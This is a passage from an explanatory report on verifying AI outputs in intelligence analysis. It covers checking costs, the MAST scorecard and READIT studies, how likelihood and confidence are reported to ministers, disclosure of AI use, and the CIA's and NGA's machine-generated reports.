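Dstl concedes part of this objection. Its guide says that AI can cut the time a decision takes from days or weeks to minutes, but that people spend some of the time saved working out why the system gave its answer. Some analysts told its researchers they felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". Dstl still thinks the effort worthwhile because it leads to better decisions. That would justify using the tools, but an agency that bought them to save time would also want to know how much time they save once this effort is counted.

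The answer depends on whether an output is quicker to check than to produce. Examining all 10,000 tiles would take about 83 hours. With the detector, suppose the specialist spends two minutes on each of the 109 flagged tiles and 20 minutes in total on the extra unflagged ones. If 15 tiles still look suspicious and each takes another half-hour, the total is about eleven and a half hours. Even a careful process saves most of the time, because the specialist doesn't have to examine thousands of the unflagged tiles.

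An analyst who spends five minutes on each of 200 reports needs almost 17 hours to read them all. If she has a model summarise them and then checks every sentence of the summary, she may have to open nearly all the reports and will save little or no time. She could instead check only the three claims that her judgement depends on, which would take an hour if each claim cites four reports. But she would then have read only 12 of the 200 reports, and she cannot know what the summary left out of the other 188. She saves time by not reading those reports, so she should not describe her work as a review of all 200.

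An agency may not save time even when its individual analysts do. If a tool doubles drafts from 12 a day to 24 and the agency still has only enough reviewers for 12, the other 12 must wait or each draft gets half as much attention. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* warns of "asynchronous modernization" and argues that validation and expert judgement become more valuable as information moves faster. An agency that plans for faster drafting therefore needs to plan for more reviewing.

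In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, is concerned about a harm that would not appear in such calculations. He argues that digital platforms reward speed and easily readable results, and that this gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. The pressure comes from how the work is set up rather than from anyone's intention, and it seldom causes an immediate error. If he is right, an agency could measure faster production and a steady error rate while its analysts slowly understood less about their subjects. He wants analysts to choose their "posture" explicitly. That could mean recording at the start whether a task calls for a quick answer or a deep one, so that nobody later mistakes one for the other.

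Edmondson's essay is an argument rather than an experiment, but it helps show what other advice leaves out. Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute focus on what an agency must know about a system, including its error rates and limits. Dstl's guide focuses on the people using the system. It recommends letting analysts help choose the measures of success, trying tools in real work, and giving analysts the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, before and after a tool arrives. An agency needs both kinds of information, but the loss that worries Edmondson could go unnoticed even when a system is well documented and analysts find the task easy. The agency could check for that loss by occasionally asking analysts to explain a subject without the tool.

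An agency can also use its records to reduce the amount of checking. If specialists have made 300 thorough checks of one kind of output and found no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. (This follows from the rule of three, which says that with no errors in *n* independent checks, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 ÷ *n*.) The agency could then check only a sample of those outputs, provided the material and the software stay the same. It could not estimate the error rate this way from 300 cases in which people merely clicked "accept".

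People may come to fill in the record without thinking. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, which supports showing one's work, warns that tradecraft can become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". If every entry says "reviewed and accepted", the record adds paperwork without ensuring that anyone checks the output. Short records with room for a specific reason are probably better than long forms. Dstl advises telling analysts that its workload questionnaire is not a review of their performance. Managers could use a record of analysts' decisions to judge them, so the same assurance would be harder to give. Without some limit on that use, however, analysts may write whatever seems safest.

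### Rating tools against the analytic standards

The model owner can use the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) to compare tools before approving one. A rater scores each tool against the nine US analytic standards, giving it 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent) on each. A group from government and industry devised MAST in a 2019 programme sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes it in full.

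Some analytic standards are easy to apply to software. A summarising tool does well on the standard of separating information from judgement if it shows how many reports a summary came from and links to them, and if its documentation explains the assumptions behind its data and model. It does badly on the standard of considering alternatives if it gives only one summary of noisy material that could support several.

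Blasch and colleagues rated three tools as illustrations, and the scores for two of them, ACT and WATCHMAN, show how much tools can differ. ACT matches chat messages with objects that software is tracking on video, while WATCHMAN searches and combines more than 30 sources over a long period.

| Standard | What it asks of a tool | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Information on the quality of its data and methods | 3 | 3 |
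| Uncertainty | A statement of how uncertain its results are | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | A clear line between source material and derived results | 1 | 3 |
| Alternatives | Other possible results when the data is poor | 0 | 3 |
| Customer relevance | A fit with what the user needs | 2 | 3 |
| Logic | Clear reasoning from data to result | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency | An account of what has changed since earlier results | 2 | 3 |
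| Accuracy | Clear and precise results, with their likelihood | 3 | 2 |
| Visualisation | Helpful displays | 2 | 3 |

Although ACT scored zero for alternatives, Blasch and colleagues considered it good enough for reporting events as they happen, when nobody has time to weigh options. They leave users to decide what score is acceptable and warn that transparency can make a tool slower, costlier and more complicated to use.

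The accuracy scores need the most care. ACT received a 3 because users could verify its timing, likelihood and accuracy by eye, and WATCHMAN received a 2 because it provided some narratives based on several kinds of source, but neither entry gives an error rate. Under the US standard behind this row, analysts should make accurate judgements and express them clearly. When rating software, it is easy to consider only the clarity. The launcher detector could score well for its neat boxes and stated likelihoods even though most of its flags are wrong. A model owner should therefore read a MAST score alongside results from tests on the agency's own material.

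Adding up the ratings can also hide a serious weakness. Some later researchers scored each of the nine standards from 1 to 4 and used the total. A tool with the lowest rating for sourcing and the highest for everything else would get 33 out of 36. An agency would do better to set a minimum for each standard that matters to the approved use.

### Designing a tool with MAST, and testing the result

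Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, turned the scorecard into a design method. (The name stands for Principles-based Approach for Designing Trustworthy, Human-centered AI using MAST Methodology.) It has nine steps after a preliminary one:

- **Step 0:** talk to the people who would use the tool and find out where it could help.
- **Steps 1 and 2:** decide what it should do, and set a target rating for each MAST standard.
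- **Steps 3 and 4:** think of features that would meet the targets, and combine them into mock-ups.
- **Steps 5 and 6:** have outsiders rate the mock-ups, then revise, discard or keep them.
- **Steps 7 to 9:** build a working version, have likely users try realistic tasks with it, and decide whether it is ready.

The researchers tried the method on READIT, a tool that summarises large collections of text for intelligence reports. They designed a basic version with only what a user needed to finish the task, and a full version that added information about the data, explanations and more ways to explore the results.

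In the first test, 43 people recruited online watched a video tour of a mock-up of a tool for monitoring social media for threats. Twenty-six saw the basic version and 17 saw the full one. Those who saw the full version rated it significantly higher on all nine standards except customer relevance, and reported more trust in it. But these ratings came from people who had only watched a video, and they did not show that the tool would work. The project's advisers said the design could not become a credible working tool, and the team had no suitable data for it. The team redesigned both the tool and the task.

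In the second test, which was closer to real conditions, twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used a working version of READIT to look for signs of a terrorist plot in thousands of fictitious news reports. Average ratings for the full version were again higher on every standard except customer relevance. Of the three kinds of trust that one questionnaire measured, only trust in the system's purpose was significantly higher. The analysts took about ten minutes longer with the full version, and the paper does not establish whether they spent that time finding mistakes or getting used to the extra screens.

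*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi and Ba, 2023) describes the wider project, which tested MAST on summarising text and on verifying people's identities at a security checkpoint. People generally gave higher MAST ratings to the versions designed to earn them, and the ratings had a strong positive correlation with trust. The experiment with 23 analysts was part of the same project, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

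These results show that designers can build features that users recognise as meeting the standards, but not that analysts reach better judgements with the tool. Cohen and colleagues say that higher scores need not mean better performance, and more trust is an improvement only if the output is trustworthy. A more useful test would be to plant false claims among the true ones and count how many of each the analysts accepted with each version. It would also need a newer summariser, because READIT's model predates the current generation of chatbots.

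The READIT study offers some support for giving analysts a page about a tool's limits. READIT's "About" tab, which described the system, was among the features most strongly associated with trust in the system's purpose. But the analysts with the full version received all the features together, so the study could not isolate the tab's effect.

### Training analysts to disagree with the machine

The workflow depends on the analyst being able to form a view of her own worth recording, and she may never learn to do so if software has done the routine work since she started. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors that teach junior analysts to think through problems and develop judgement. That would also weaken review in the long run, because junior analysts later become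 reviewers.

Dstl's guide draws on work about how pilots learn. A pilot first practises keeping an aircraft balanced until it becomes automatic, then learns rules for known situations, and only later gains the knowledge to handle unfamiliar ones. By analogy, an imagery trainee needs to look at many photographs without a detector before she can tell when it is wrong. This fits the experiments in which people improved on an AI mainly at tasks they already did well alone, though none of those experiments followed trainees over time.

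Recording provisional views can also train junior specialists. A junior specialist records her view of a tile, sees the detector's output, and discusses any difference with a more experienced colleague. When the thermal image arrives, they find out which was right. Over a few months, she builds a record of the kinds of vehicle that she and the detector each get wrong.

Training analysts to use language models requires prepared exercises, because they may otherwise never learn which sentences were false. An instructor could give trainees a summary of 20 reports. The summary would include an invented detail, two claims that trace back to the same informant, and a surprising claim that is true, and it would leave out a caveat. The instructor should score false rejections as well as false acceptances, then repeat the exercise with a ten-minute limit to see which checks the trainees drop.

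## How should machine uncertainty be reported to decision-makers?

After finishing her work on the port, the analyst knows the detector's error rates, what the specialist saw in the photograph and what nobody has checked. The minister will read one paragraph, in which the analyst has to convey how likely it is that the launcher is there and how good the evidence is. She also has to decide whether to mention the detector at all.

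### Two separate statements

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks something is. Analytic confidence is how solid she thinks the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood are. If she predicts a fair coin toss, the likelihood of heads is 50 per cent and her confidence is high, because nothing she could learn beforehand would change the figure. If she gives a 50 per cent chance that a secretive government will test a missile this month, her confidence may be low, because one good report could move the figure to 20 or 80 per cent.

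ODNI requires US analysts to explain the basis for both the likelihood they assign to an event and their confidence in that judgement. They should name the causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and where appropriate say what new evidence would change the judgement. They may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that a test is likely" breaks the rule. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published in March 2025, also distinguishes likelihood from confidence.

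Both countries also fix what the probability words mean.

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
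| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The US and British scales are similar but do not match exactly. An event with a 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming. The British scale also leaves gaps between its ranges. A flag from the launcher detector, on its own, means an 8 per cent chance of a launcher, which falls into one of those gaps but is "very unlikely" on the US scale. "Very unlikely" is correct, but a minister could take it as a reason to ignore the port, even though a flagged tile is about 80 times as likely to hold a launcher as a tile picked at random. Analysts sometimes need to add a sentence explaining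 why an unlikely event still deserves attention.

The US directive has no official scale for analytic confidence. ODNI lists what confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but does not say what separates "moderate" from "high". Because the label means little on its own, the analyst has to give her reasons.

Known error rates should inform the likelihood an analyst reports, and uncertainty about those rates should lower her stated confidence in it. Suppose that 28 of 350 similar flags proved correct in one test and 2 of 25 in another. Both give 8 per cent, but the first test is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6 to 11 per cent and the second with a rate of about 2 to 25 per cent. The analyst would start from the same likelihood in both cases but have less confidence in it after the smaller test. She would also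 lower her confidence if the test had included no decoys, because she would not know how much decoys would change the rate.

### How readers understand probability words

An official scale helps only if readers know it and apply it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) with 924 people online, using the US scale. Some saw only the words, some could click to open the full table, some could hover over a word to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time on average with words alone, and 66 per cent with the range in brackets. The table and the hovering text made little difference.

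*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports how readers in 24 countries interpreted the probability words in climate reports. They took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended. Adding numerical ranges brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings. If ministers read in the same way, they will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the analyst meant, and "very likely" a lower one.

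*Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) reports two experiments, one of which included 41 intelligence analysts. Most participants outside the profession preferred numbers to words. The analysts were about equally split, although most people in both groups thought numbers more informative. Both groups also treated likelihood and confidence as if they measured the same thing. The US ban on putting the two in one sentence is meant to prevent this confusion, but readers can confuse them just as easily in neighbouring sentences. Giving a reason for the confidence level probably helps more, because "our confidence is low because we have one photograph" is hard to misread as a statement about probability.

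None of these experiments tested ministers, who see the same vocabulary every week and can ask what it means. But officials change jobs, and assessments reach readers who have never seen the scale. Defence Intelligence, the British military's assessment body, publicly explained why its updates on the war in Ukraine used terms such as "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". In The Cipher Brief, a former insider proposed, as a reform, an easier gauge of probability for both analysts and customers.

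Printing a numerical range in brackets after a probability word adds no precision, because the word already stands for that range. The usual objection that numbers suggest more precision than the analyst has is therefore weak against ranges, though it is fair against a single figure such as "63 per cent". The objection is stronger when machine outputs are involved, because a reader who sees "55 to 75 per cent" in a report that also mentions software may assume that the software calculated it. The analyst should say that the range is her own judgement.

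### What senior officials wanted to know

The main public evidence on how decision-makers react to machine-learning outputs comes from an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies discussed a fictional threat to an election, using outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classification system.

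The officials examined these outputs much more sceptically than they normally examine intelligence. All were uncomfortable with results from a model that nobody could interpret. They wanted corroboration from sources that people could follow, and context from secret and open reporting. A minority asked for technical detail, such as how the model was trained, how it had performed in tests and where it had been used before. Others did not know what to make of the outputs, and one participant admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that they did not feel able to make a decision.

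Having a technical expert in the room raised the officials' confidence, as did the prospect of a formal scheme for approving models. One official said they could not make a policy decision on such reporting without discussing the model with an expert. The officials also trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They would use an output to start an investigation or direct the collection of more information, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

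This preference is partly sensible. A detector can learn what launchers look like from thousands of labelled pictures, but nobody has thousands of labelled examples of why governments move launchers. Yet an official who is less cautious whenever the question is about an event will sometimes trust unreliable output. "There is a launcher on the quay" is a claim about an event, and the detector's flags are wrong eleven times in twelve. For such claims, the rarity of the target affects reliability at least as much as the kind of question does.

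The demand for corroboration can also go wrong, since these officials might well have accepted the partner agency's bulletin about the port as a second source. Analysts who report corroboration should therefore state whether the sources are independent.

The design limits what anyone can conclude from the exercise. Sixteen people discussed one scenario together, so their views were not independent, and Hughes and colleagues note that those with technical knowledge led the conversation while others dropped out of parts of it. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious. No comparison group received the same report attributed to a human source. Because the scenario had no right answer, the exercise could show what made officials comfortable but not whether it improved their decisions.

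It also took place in January 2024, before many officials had much experience of these tools. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI, and even suggest that briefings may become unnecessary. That prediction may be accurate, but an agency should cut back assurance only when its own records justify it, because officials' familiarity with AI is not evidence that a system works.

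### Reducing many measures to one rating

An interviewee in the Turing study thought a report had gone wrong if it required "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". Hughes and colleagues cite the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of readers lacking the skill that reports required. The UK's public inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs.

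Their solution is to simplify the technical measures at each stage between the model and the minister:

1. The analyst receives several measures of the system's performance, such as error rates at different thresholds, along with information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. She reduces these to two: the model's accuracy, and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. She combines the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating for the model's outputs.
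4. The rating helps her choose the probability term and write the statement of analytic confidence.

Having analysts simplify the measures of uncertainty for decision-makers is attractive because every assessment already works in much the same way. A minister doesn't see each informant's full record either. The problem is that the analyst has to simplify the measures before she considers which question they are meant to help answer.

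Two detectors search the same 10,000 tiles for the same 10 launchers. Detector A is the one from the earlier examples, and detector B is set to raise far fewer alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Empty tiles flagged | 100 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Chance that a flag is right | 8% | 83% |
| Launchers missed | 1 | 5 |

If the minister asks whether there is a launcher at the port, a flag from B is much better evidence than one from A. But A is the better detector for judging whether the agency has found all the launchers in the region, because B misses half of them. B has the higher overall accuracy, so an analyst who kept only that figure would rely on B for both questions and reassure the minister about the region using the detector that misses more launchers.

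Consistency can also mislead. A detector that mistakes a certain decoy for a launcher will probably do so every time, and its record will look steady until someone inspects the decoy. The combined rating can give the same "medium" to a system that is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of material and to one that is right 95 per cent of the time in summer and 45 per cent in snow. The analyst can allow for the first system's known error rate, but she needs to ask about the weather before she can judge how far to rely on the second.

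The name "statistical confidence" may also confuse a reader who has just learned to tell likelihood from analytic confidence, because it describes neither. An analyst could count the same weakness twice if she lowers the likelihood because the rating is poor and then lowers her confidence for the same reason. She avoids this by using the error rate to set the likelihood and her doubts about the error rate to set her confidence, as above.

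A rating could still help the agency decide which outputs a technical specialist should look at. It would work better if the analyst rated a particular use of a particular output, once she knew the question, and added the main reason in words: "Low: nobody has tested this detector against decoys." Unlike "low" alone, the reason would still be clear when it reached the minister. This assumes that the analyst can read the measures. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, a 2026 primer for all-source analysts that has not been peer-reviewed, warns that most of them receive little training in what such outputs represent.

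### A plain judgement with a technical annex

Hughes and colleagues recommend layered reporting because the officials in the exercise differed widely in technical knowledge. The assessment itself should make sense to someone with no technical background, and readers who want more can ask for details of the system's performance and limits, perhaps in an annex.

US sourcing rules already use layers of detail. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts can combine short citations, longer descriptions of a source's quality and a summary of the whole source base, but should avoid exhaustive lists. They could describe a detector in the same way.

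Here is a bad sentence about the port:

> AI analysis indicates with 81 per cent confidence that a missile launcher has arrived at the north quay, so a test is likely.

The 81 per cent is the detector's score, not a probability or the analyst's confidence. "AI analysis indicates" leaves out the specialist who examined the photograph, and the sentence does not mention a decoy. Its last few words move from the vehicle to the government's intentions as if one followed from the other.

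Suppose that, after weighing all the evidence, the analyst puts the chance of a real launcher at about 65 per cent. A better version takes more than one sentence:

> The vehicle at the north quay is likely (55 to 75 per cent) to be a real missile launcher. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it relies mainly on one photograph and we cannot rule out a decoy. Software flagged the vehicle, and a specialist then examined the image. We have requested a thermal image, which could change our view.

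The likelihood of a missile test needs a separate judgement. If the launcher is 65 per cent likely to be real, and a real launcher would have a 60 per cent chance of being there for a test, the chance of a test with this launcher is 39 per cent (0.65 × 0.60), which is "unlikely" on the US scale. A minister who read "likely a launcher" followed by "likely there for a test" would almost certainly conclude that a test was likely.

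The annex could then hold the detector's version, the minimum facts about its scores and the name of someone who can answer questions.

Layering a report risks pushing awkward caveats into the annex. An editor might treat the possibility of a decoy as a technical matter and move it there, but a minister might respond quite differently to a launcher and to a wooden model of one. A caveat belongs in the main text if the decision-maker might act differently on learning it, while details such as the detector's version number can go in the annex.

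Hughes and colleagues also suggest short, optional briefings just before important meetings, drawing on the government's network of chief scientific advisers, so that ministers don't have to interpret an annex on their own. However, the people who most need a briefing may be the least likely to attend if it is optional. The exercise also showed the problem with meetings where only a few people understand the technology. A chair could reduce this problem by asking the non-technical officials for their questions first.

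### When to say that AI was used

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 505, requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients of intelligence data when the agencies' AI produced or "substantially influenced" it. A watermark is one acceptable way to do this. Agencies may omit the notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

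The notice clause covers anyone who receives the data, so the imagery specialist's agency would have to notify the all-source analyst as well as the minister. Without that notice, the analyst would not know about the detector and could not tell the minister about it.

The notice clause leaves two difficulties. It sets no threshold for substantial influence. A detector that supplies the only evidence of a launcher clearly qualifies, unlike a spelling checker, but most uses fall somewhere between. The directive also exempts free public AI tools from everything except one provision on risk management, provided that the agency has not modified them and staff use them on the same terms as everyone else. The notice clause would therefore not apply to a summary of press reports that an analyst lawfully produced with such a chatbot, even though the agency would know less about that chatbot than about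 its own systems.

A second set of rules, ICS 206-01, partly fills the gap. It sets the standard for citing publicly available and commercial information, and ODNI revised it in December 2024 to cover AI for the first time. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, which analysts have to cite in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. For a system that recognises objects in images, those details include its training, its accuracy rate and the threshold in use. For a language model, they include the version and the prompt, since either can change the answer.

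Treating AI as a source usefully reminds analysts that a model, like an informant, has limited access to information and a record of being right or wrong. But a model that summarises ten reports provides no evidence beyond them, so analysts still have to cite the reports themselves.

Bob Wilkinson, a retired army intelligence officer who trains people in open-source work, told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis across the US agencies, so it also affects analysts who are not open-source specialists. Pangea Research explains that a full assessment needs descriptions of source quality, while a daily media summary mainly has to identify where each item came from. When a source changes quickly and has shaped the conclusions, analysts must keep a record of it for at least a year.

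Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, was circulating some products made entirely by machine, in a template that identified them as machine-made. Such a label is easy to apply and understand because the whole product has one origin. It would be much less informative on a report in which a machine found a vehicle, a person examined it and a second machine translated a telephone call.

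### The case against labelling everything

Hughes and colleagues oppose labelling every use of AI. Sometimes the software plays so small a part, such as helping to corroborate a source, that mentioning it would burden the reader needlessly. A label can also change decision-makers' views without giving them any information about the evidence. Details about a tool may lead them to give it more weight than it deserves and neglect other sources, or they might dismiss a sound output because an unrelated AI system had recently failed in public.

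Once most analysts use a language model for something, a notice that AI contributed will appear on nearly every report, and readers will start to ignore it.

Participants in the study generally thought that most finished reports need only a statement that AI was used, because the analyst has already taken the system's limits into account. This statement adds little if the analyst has done so, and if she has not, the minister cannot tell from it which sentence to doubt. A short description of what the machine did and who checked it seems better and takes hardly more space, as in "software first flagged the vehicle, and a specialist then examined the image".

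The analyst can decide whether to mention an output by again asking whether she would write the same judgement without it. If not, she should tell the minister in the text that she used a machine's output. Otherwise, she need only keep the details in the agency's records, although US analysts would still have to follow the notice and citation rules.

| What the machine did | What to tell the minister | What to keep in the annex or record |
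|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling of a draft | Nothing | Nothing, unless agency rules require it |
| Translated a call that a linguist then replayed | Nothing | The software, and the linguist's check |
| Translated a call that nobody replayed, which supports the main judgement | That the wording comes from an unchecked machine translation | The software and the original recording |
| Chose 200 reports out of 10,000 for the analyst to read | That she read a selection, if a missed report could change the judgement | How the software ranked the reports, and any sample of the rest |
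| Flagged the vehicle that the judgement is about | That software flagged it and a specialist examined it | Version, threshold and test results |

Labels are more likely to miss triage than other machine uses, because no sentence in the finished report comes from the software. Yet triage may have influenced the judgement more than a translation did. Telling a minister "We read 200 reports, which software selected from 10,000" is more useful than a watermark, and lets the minister ask what was in the other 9,800.

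### Whether the British guidance has appeared

In April 2024, Hughes and colleagues asked PHIA to write two pieces of guidance. One would provide standard terms for the limits of AI outputs, and the other would set the threshold for telling decision-makers that AI had contributed.

In March 2025 PHIA published its explanation of the probability scale and its confidence ratings, together with its Common Analytical Standards. These are general rules for all intelligence assessments. As of October 2026, PHIA seems to have published no guidance specifically on reporting AI uncertainty or on when to disclose the use of AI. British analysts may still have such guidance, since an intelligence body may well keep it internal.

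The general standards already partly cover machine uncertainty. PHIA expects analysts to use the official scale for probability, and to state and explain the meaning of any other probabilistic language. A detector's score and a model's "highly confident" both count as other probabilistic language, so an analyst who copies either into an assessment has to explain what it means. The standards would be easier to apply if PHIA said this explicitly and gave an example.

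## What changes when a machine drafts the whole report?

In most of the examples so far, a person wrote the assessment, even if she started from a machine's detection, translation or summary. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that works on technology and national security.

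### What the CIA said and what the press added

Accounts of Ellis's speech disagree about how much of the report AI produced. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the agency used AI to generate the report. Politico, in a story reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called it the CIA's first "autonomous" intelligence report. That was the reporter's word, and neither article quotes what Ellis said about the report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* retold the Politico story and changed "autonomous" to "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no humans were involved. But the organiser's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted", which could mean that a person planned and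 edited it.

The kind of report is also unclear. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a technologist's account of the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If that is right, the AI may have written up what a source said, a much narrower job than an all-source assessment. But the news stories do not mention the directorate, so this detail rests on one blog post. None of these accounts identifies the report's subject or readers, or says whether anyone checked it first. The announcement is therefore poor evidence that AI can do an all-source analyst's job.

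Ellis said the CIA would build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms "within the next couple of years". These co-workers, a classified form of generative AI, would help with "basic tasks" such as drafting key judgements, editing for clarity, comparing drafts with tradecraft standards and picking out trends for analysts to examine. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, some of them for translation and processing large datasets. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

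He also said that the co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that human beings would be "the ones making key decisions". These statements leave the analyst's role in drafting largely unclear. A key judgement is the main conclusion of an assessment, so a tool that drafts one does some of the thinking unless the analyst has already reached her own conclusion. "Key decisions" could mean that a person approves every assessment, or only that people decide what the United States does in response.

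Later speeches have not made this clearer. In June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and correct its course as it went, and that "only people can decide which path to follow" (prepared text in CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). Ellis said in September that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk. Neither account mentions the machine-generated report.

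### Machine-made products at another agency

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was circulating machine-made products at least ten months before Ellis spoke. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described them as "100 percent machine-generated" in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Semafor's suggestion that the CIA's report may have been the first without human involvement could therefore be true only of written reports, and it may not be true even of those.

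NGA's label shows readers whether a machine examined the image or only distributed the product. A similar breakdown would clear up most of the confusion about the CIA's report by showing whether AI chose the sources, wrote the text, or both. Whitworth also said people may need to double-check a model's work on targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

NGA plans to become an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, explained part of the plan in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*: analysts first run computer vision on a new image, then add their own interpretation, which the agency structures as data and feeds back into its AI systems.

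This should make later analysis faster, but the analyst sees the machine's answer before she forms her own. If it leads her into a mistake, the agency will feed that mistake back to the system as an expert's finding, and the next version will be more likely to repeat it. NGA could limit the damage by marking the observations analysts made before seeing the machine's output and giving them more weight in training.

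### Reviewing a draft that nobody researched

A reviewer can ask a human analyst why she trusted one source over another or rejected an alternative. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that machine drafting removes the person who graded the sources, weighed the alternatives and wrote the judgement, so the reviewer has no one to question, even though the document looks the same as before.

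Omissions are the hardest fault to see. Suppose a model drafts the assessment of the port from 200 reports and cites 12 of them. One of the other 188 quotes a dockworker who watched two men lift the supposed missile by hand. An analyst who left that report out would probably have read it, and her reviewer could ask why she dismissed it. When the model leaves it out, perhaps nobody in the agency has read it, and the 12 accurate citations give the reviewer no reason to look for it.

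He could open 20 of the unused reports at random, which would take 100 minutes at five minutes a report. If four of the 188 pointed to a decoy, he would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only the dockworker's did, the chance would be 11 per cent. He would probably do better to search the unused reports for evidence against the draft's conclusion, using words such as "decoy" and "dummy". But the dockworker may not have used any of those words, so the search could also miss that report.

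Fluent prose also makes weak sourcing harder to notice. SC Media gives the example of a tidy two-page assessment with the phrase "we assess with moderate confidence". Nothing in it reveals whether anyone weighed the evidence or the phrase came from a template. A list of sources at the end does not help, because the reader cannot tell which source supports which claim. SC Media's remedy is for every generated report to carry three things that a reader can check:

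- a graded source for each claim;
- the reason for each level of confidence;
- a mark separating what the software found in a source from what it inferred.

It also proposes that the producer log the alternative explanations, but concedes that a reader cannot tell from the log whether those were the right ones.

But a language model can fill in all these fields as fluently as it writes the report. "Confidence is moderate because reporting is limited" would suit almost any assessment. The reviewer learns more by removing the source report that supposedly supports the confidence level and running the request again. If the level stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

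The reviewer also needs to know what the decision-maker asked. In ExecutiveBiz, Daniel Suitor lists the customer's question, the unresolved gaps and the agency's earlier judgement among the things that should stay with a draft. Without the question, the reviewer might approve a well-sourced account of whether a missile test is likely when the minister had asked whether the launcher was real.

### Eighty hours of checking a day

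Suppose a tool produces 40 drafts a day, each with 60 factual claims, and a reviewer needs two minutes to compare a claim with its source. Checking everything would take 40 × 60 × 2 = 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the agency would need 14 reviewers. The two-minute figure is an assumption. At one minute per claim the total would be 40 hours, and at five minutes it would be 200.

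Now suppose that the office has four reviewers, who can do a combined 24 hours of checking a day, and that 2 per cent of the claims, or 48 a day, are false. If the errors are independent, about 28 of the 40 drafts contain at least one. The table compares ways of using the reviewers, assuming they catch every false claim they check.

| What the reviewers do | Hours | False claims left | Drafts with a false claim |
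|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48 | 28 |
| Check 12 drafts completely | 24 | 34 | 20 |
| Check 18 claims in every draft | 24 | 34 | 23 |
| Check only the claims that a second program flags | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If the agency checks every claim in 12 of the 40 drafts, it removes as many false claims as it would by spreading the same effort across all 40. It also gets 12 drafts whose claims all match their sources, instead of none.

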